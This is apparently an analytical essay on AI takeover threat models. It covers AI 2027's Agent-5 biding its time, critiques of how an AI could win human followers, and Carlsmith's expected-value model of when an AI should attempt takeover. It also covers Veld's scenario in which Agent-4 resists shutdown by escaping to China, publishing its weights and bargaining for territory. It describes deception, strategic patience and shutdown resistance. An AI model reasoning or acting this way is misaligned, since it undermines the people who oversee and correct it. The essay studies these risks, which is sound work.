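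*AI 2027* claims that its plot would make sense even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist. If so, experiments on persuasion matter less to the scenario than how officials behave when they fear a rival. The claim is plausible for the committee, which had already decided that things were probably fine. It is less plausible for 2028, when the plot requires two hostile militaries to remove people from their decision-making. By then Agent-5 has advantages besides political skill, since the officials who would have to restrain it talk to it for hours a day and would feel helpless without it.

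In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup in December 2027, but humans could probably still shut it down, so it waits about two and a half years. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that the AI systems are in no rush and want to be almost certain that they could survive on their own. Yet the scenario describes that December as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control. For much of the time after that, people could in principle still refuse to build factories or approve plans, but they never do, because life keeps improving and anyone who objects sounds like a crank.

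Opposition politicians and rival companies would have a lot to gain from exposing Agent-5, so this long silence may be the least realistic part of the scenario. The vote by OpenBrain's committee also looks a little less likely after OpenAI's pause in September 2026. But the pause lasted only 11 days, and OpenBrain's committee fears losing a two-month lead.

Lifland admits that the details of the scenario are unlikely. He recalls putting the probability that the AI ends up with those particular goals at perhaps 10% or 20%. The overall outcome can be more likely than the details, because an AI may have several ways to get past each obstacle. Suppose it faces five obstacles and has one method for each, which works 70% of the time. It gets past all five only 17% of the time. If it has a second, independent method for each obstacle that works equally often, its chance rises to 62%. To refute a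 scenario like this, critics have to show that most of the ways past some obstacle fail, not just that one event is implausible.

In July 2025, a note added to *AI 2027* put the median forecast for an AI that matches the best human programmers a year and a half later than before, though 2027 remained a serious possibility. A delay would give officials more time to learn the systems' faults, but also give the systems more time to build a good record.

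### How an AI would get people to follow it

A critique on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that three older articles on AI takeover, by Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, never properly explain how an AI would gain control of large groups of people. It points out that Napoleon and Genghis Khan won followers less through brilliance than through presence, oratory and a record of victories. An AI that communicates by text or video would struggle to inspire the same loyalty. It could use a front man, but then it would depend on him. It could pay people, but governments can freeze its money. If it somehow got territory of its own, other countries could blockade it. Even Vladimir Putin, who has a state and an army, has great difficulty imposing his will.

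The critic also doubts that an AI could build new weapons quickly. The F-35 fighter took about 15 years to get from initial design to large-scale production, and an unfamiliar technology such as a nanofactory would need years of experiments. A ten-year project also needs suppliers and staff who cooperate the whole time without asking what it is for.

One commenter replied that many people in history have ruled from behind the throne without a title, though the person on the throne sometimes rebelled. An AI might not need a front man if it could gather followers like Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that a chatbot was sentient. The commenter also expected advanced AI systems to learn social skills by reading the whole internet and talking to millions of people.

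That last point has held up well, given how AI systems now perform against champion debaters. The commenter's answer about weapons is weaker. The commenter compares a superintelligence to speedrunners, who finish video games far faster than good players do, often without exploiting any bugs. But speedrunners are fast because they have played the same game hundreds of times, and the critic says an AI would lack that kind of experience. The commenter and the critic may not disagree much anyway. The commenter guesses that going from human-level AI to swarms of tiny robots would take between a day and five years, and supposes that the critic might say three to ten.

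The critic's examples are leaders who needed mass devotion, whereas Agent-5 needs only a committee, some officials and a public that doesn't revolt. The critique is therefore a stronger objection to stories in which an escaped AI recruits strangers and builds weapons in secret, as Sable partly does.

Some defenders of takeover scenarios accept that social standing matters. One of them divides the ability to take over into an intellectual part, resources and social status. He argues that an AI only slightly better than humans intellectually would probably start with enough resources and status to acquire the rest of what it needs. That is plausible for a system that already runs a company's research and security, because the company has given it computers and a trusted position, but an escaped copy on rented servers would have neither.

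In his article, Yudkowsky avoids the words "smart" and "intelligent" because he thinks most people hear them as words for status. He suspects that a superintelligence sounds to them like someone with even more education than a professor, which isn't very frightening. Patel thinks people confuse intelligence with power, whereas Yudkowsky thinks they confuse it with prestige and so underestimate it.

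### Whether an attempt would be worth it

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks both whether an AI could take over and whether it would choose to try. To try, it would have to be able to make long plans and carry them out. It would also have to care about results in the world far enough ahead for a takeover to help. An AI asked to get coffee within five minutes, for example, would gain nothing from a takeover that takes a year.

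An AI that meets these conditions still has to find the attempt worthwhile. According to Carlsmith, that depends on its chance of success, how much it values the world it would get, how strongly it objects to the things it would have to do on the way, how bad failure would be, and what it could get without trying. In symbols (which aren't Carlsmith's), it should try if

$$p\,(V-I)+(1-p)\,F>B$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $V$ the value of succeeding, $I$ the weight of its inhibitions, $F$ the value of a failed attempt and $B$ the value of its best peaceful alternative. The attempt is therefore worthwhile only if

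$$p>\frac{B-F}{V-I-F}$$

Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AI, a failed one 0 and the peaceful alternative 30. If the AI has no aversion to lying or killing, it should attempt a takeover when its chance of success is above 30%. If such an aversion lowers the value of success to 60, the chance must be above 50%. If the AI has no such aversion but failure is worth −50, because people would retrain it and distrust every similar system, the chance must be above about 53%.

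Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments, especially those of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, rely heavily on the idea that some AI systems could take over very easily, with near-certain success and by many routes. When success is nearly certain, the consequences of failure hardly matter, and even a small benefit can justify the attempt. Bostrom imagines an AI that has to make at least one paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that it has succeeded. This makes sense only if the AI gives up almost nothing by taking over.

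An AI's inhibitions are also less likely to prevent a takeover if it has many routes to one. Suppose each route has an 80% chance of requiring something the AI won't do. The chance that its inhibitions block every route is then 51% if there are three independent routes, but about 1% if there are 20. An AI that needs human cooperation probably has fewer routes, and most of them involve deceiving somebody. Training it to dislike deception could therefore block several at once if the training works, which Carlsmith considers an open question.

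One of Carlsmith's readers thinks the argument for fearing violent takeover would also wrongly predict violence among humans. Most people don't fully share one another's values, yet the rest of humanity hasn't used violence to strip any given person of power. But peace among humans depends partly on a low $p$, because nobody can beat everyone else, and on a decent $B$, because trade and law give most people a tolerable life. An AI with better odds or worse prospects might choose differently. Carlsmith worries more about groups of AI systems with different goals taking over together than about one doing it alone.

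Needing people doesn't make a hostile AI harmless, but it can give the AI reason to be patient. Suppose that waiting would raise its chance of success from $p_0$ to $p_1$, with a risk $h$ that people discover or replace it first. If it values both kinds of failure equally, it should wait when

$$(1-h)\,p_1>p_0$$

An AI in Agent-5's position might have a 60% chance of taking over today and a 95% chance in two years, with a 10% risk of being discovered in the meantime. Waiting gives it an 85.5% chance overall (90% of 95%). Every month of good service raises its later chance of success and lowers the risk of discovery, so the better people treat it, the longer it can behave well without hurting its chances.

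### When waiting makes things worse

Kokotajlo admits that the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027* is flawed because the AI system Agent-4 doesn't resist when people decide to shut it down. Veld's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) imagines how it might resist. Agent-4 could copy itself out of the company, but it keeps that as a last resort because it would have few computers, no alibi and no powerful allies. Instead, it lets Chinese hackers steal it and joins forces with China's leading AI system, later called Deep-2.

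The American government later orders Agent-4's shutdown, and the Chinese company freezes its copies too. Agent-4 then publishes its own weights and writes to the leaders of several dozen countries. It tells them that America shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and offers to help them catch up. The United States threatens sanctions and offers countries a share of its computing power if they let American inspectors into their data centres. More than a dozen countries refuse and start using Agent-4. Agent-4 has to compete for allies much as a human government would, but it also helps criminals so that frightened governments will turn to it for protection.

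Even so, the two AI systems put their chance of a takeover at only 10%, and much of that depends on turning humans against each other. Waiting would lower their chance, because America's own system, Elara-3, is improving faster than they are. They try to provoke the United States into a war. When that fails, they offer to leave Earth alone in return for 75% of the rest of the universe.

If the winner gets the universe, a 10% chance of winning is worth about 10% of it, so the two systems do far better by bargaining. The other side does surprisingly badly, settling for 25% when it could expect to keep about 90% by fighting. That makes sense only if it values avoiding the war at about 65% of everything beyond Earth. Avoiding a war with biological weapons might be worth a great deal, but Kokotajlo thinks the United States might have kept racing and won everything.

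In this story, Deep-2 gets 50% of the universe and Agent-4 gets 25%. Veld explains that Deep-2 has more computing power and also the trust of the Chinese leadership, which is far more powerful than any of Agent-4's hosts. A superhuman AI's share therefore depends partly on its social standing. Human support also helps Elara-3, which starts out less capable than Agent-4 but overtakes it using American computers. Agent-4 has a different advantage, because it can lie and break laws without asking anyone's permission.

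### Three routes compared

Critics and defenders of takeover scenarios sometimes talk past each other because they have different routes in mind.

| Route | How much the need for standing slows it | Warning | What would remove the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden seizure by one AI system | A lot, while people still run its power supply and chip factories | Possibly none | Machines that can maintain themselves, and a large lead over rival systems |
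| Coup led by people using AI | Less, because the leaders already hold office | Some while they prepare, then perhaps only hours | Soldiers, police and officials replaced by systems loyal to one person |
| Gradual transfer | Hardly at all, because people grant authority as it proceeds | Years of it, but no obvious moment to act | Competition, and the loss of people who could take the work back |

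The critics' argument is strongest against *sudden seizure*. A system with no allies needs years of human labour before it can do without humans, and it may get that labour only by seeming trustworthy. A seizure would probably come after a long period of delegation, as in *AI 2027*.

A takeover could also happen without an earlier failed attempt that alerts people to the danger. The defender who divides takeover ability into three parts points out that a useful warning requires an AI that can't take over but believes it can. The AI would also have to make that mistake months or years before a more capable system succeeds, so that people have time to respond. A weaker attempt might look like an ordinary fault that developers train away. Smaller accidents might still help. In Veld's scenario, an AI's software update kills four hospital patients, and the outrage prepares the government to act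 against Agent-4 later. One reader doubted that four deaths would hold the public's attention for more than a day. The attack on Hugging Face did at least lead to investigations.

In *a coup led by people*, the leaders already have the standing that an AI lacks. Carlsmith's reasoning applies to human plotters as well as to an AI, because a president who expects to go to prison after leaving office has a poor peaceful alternative and less to fear from failure. The preparations are often visible, and courts, legislators and officers can respond while the state still needs their cooperation. The need for human cooperation could end sooner for coup leaders than for a lone AI, because automating a capital's garrison is a much smaller job than automating a whole economy.

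*Gradual transfer* of power to AI requires no rebellion, and possibly no hostile AI, because the systems act with the status and authority of whoever uses them. There are many warnings, but each step looks reasonable when people take it. Laws that require human approval can slow the process, but they help much less once the people who approve the work no longer understand it. In *AI 2027*, this happens to OpenBrain's staff within a few months.
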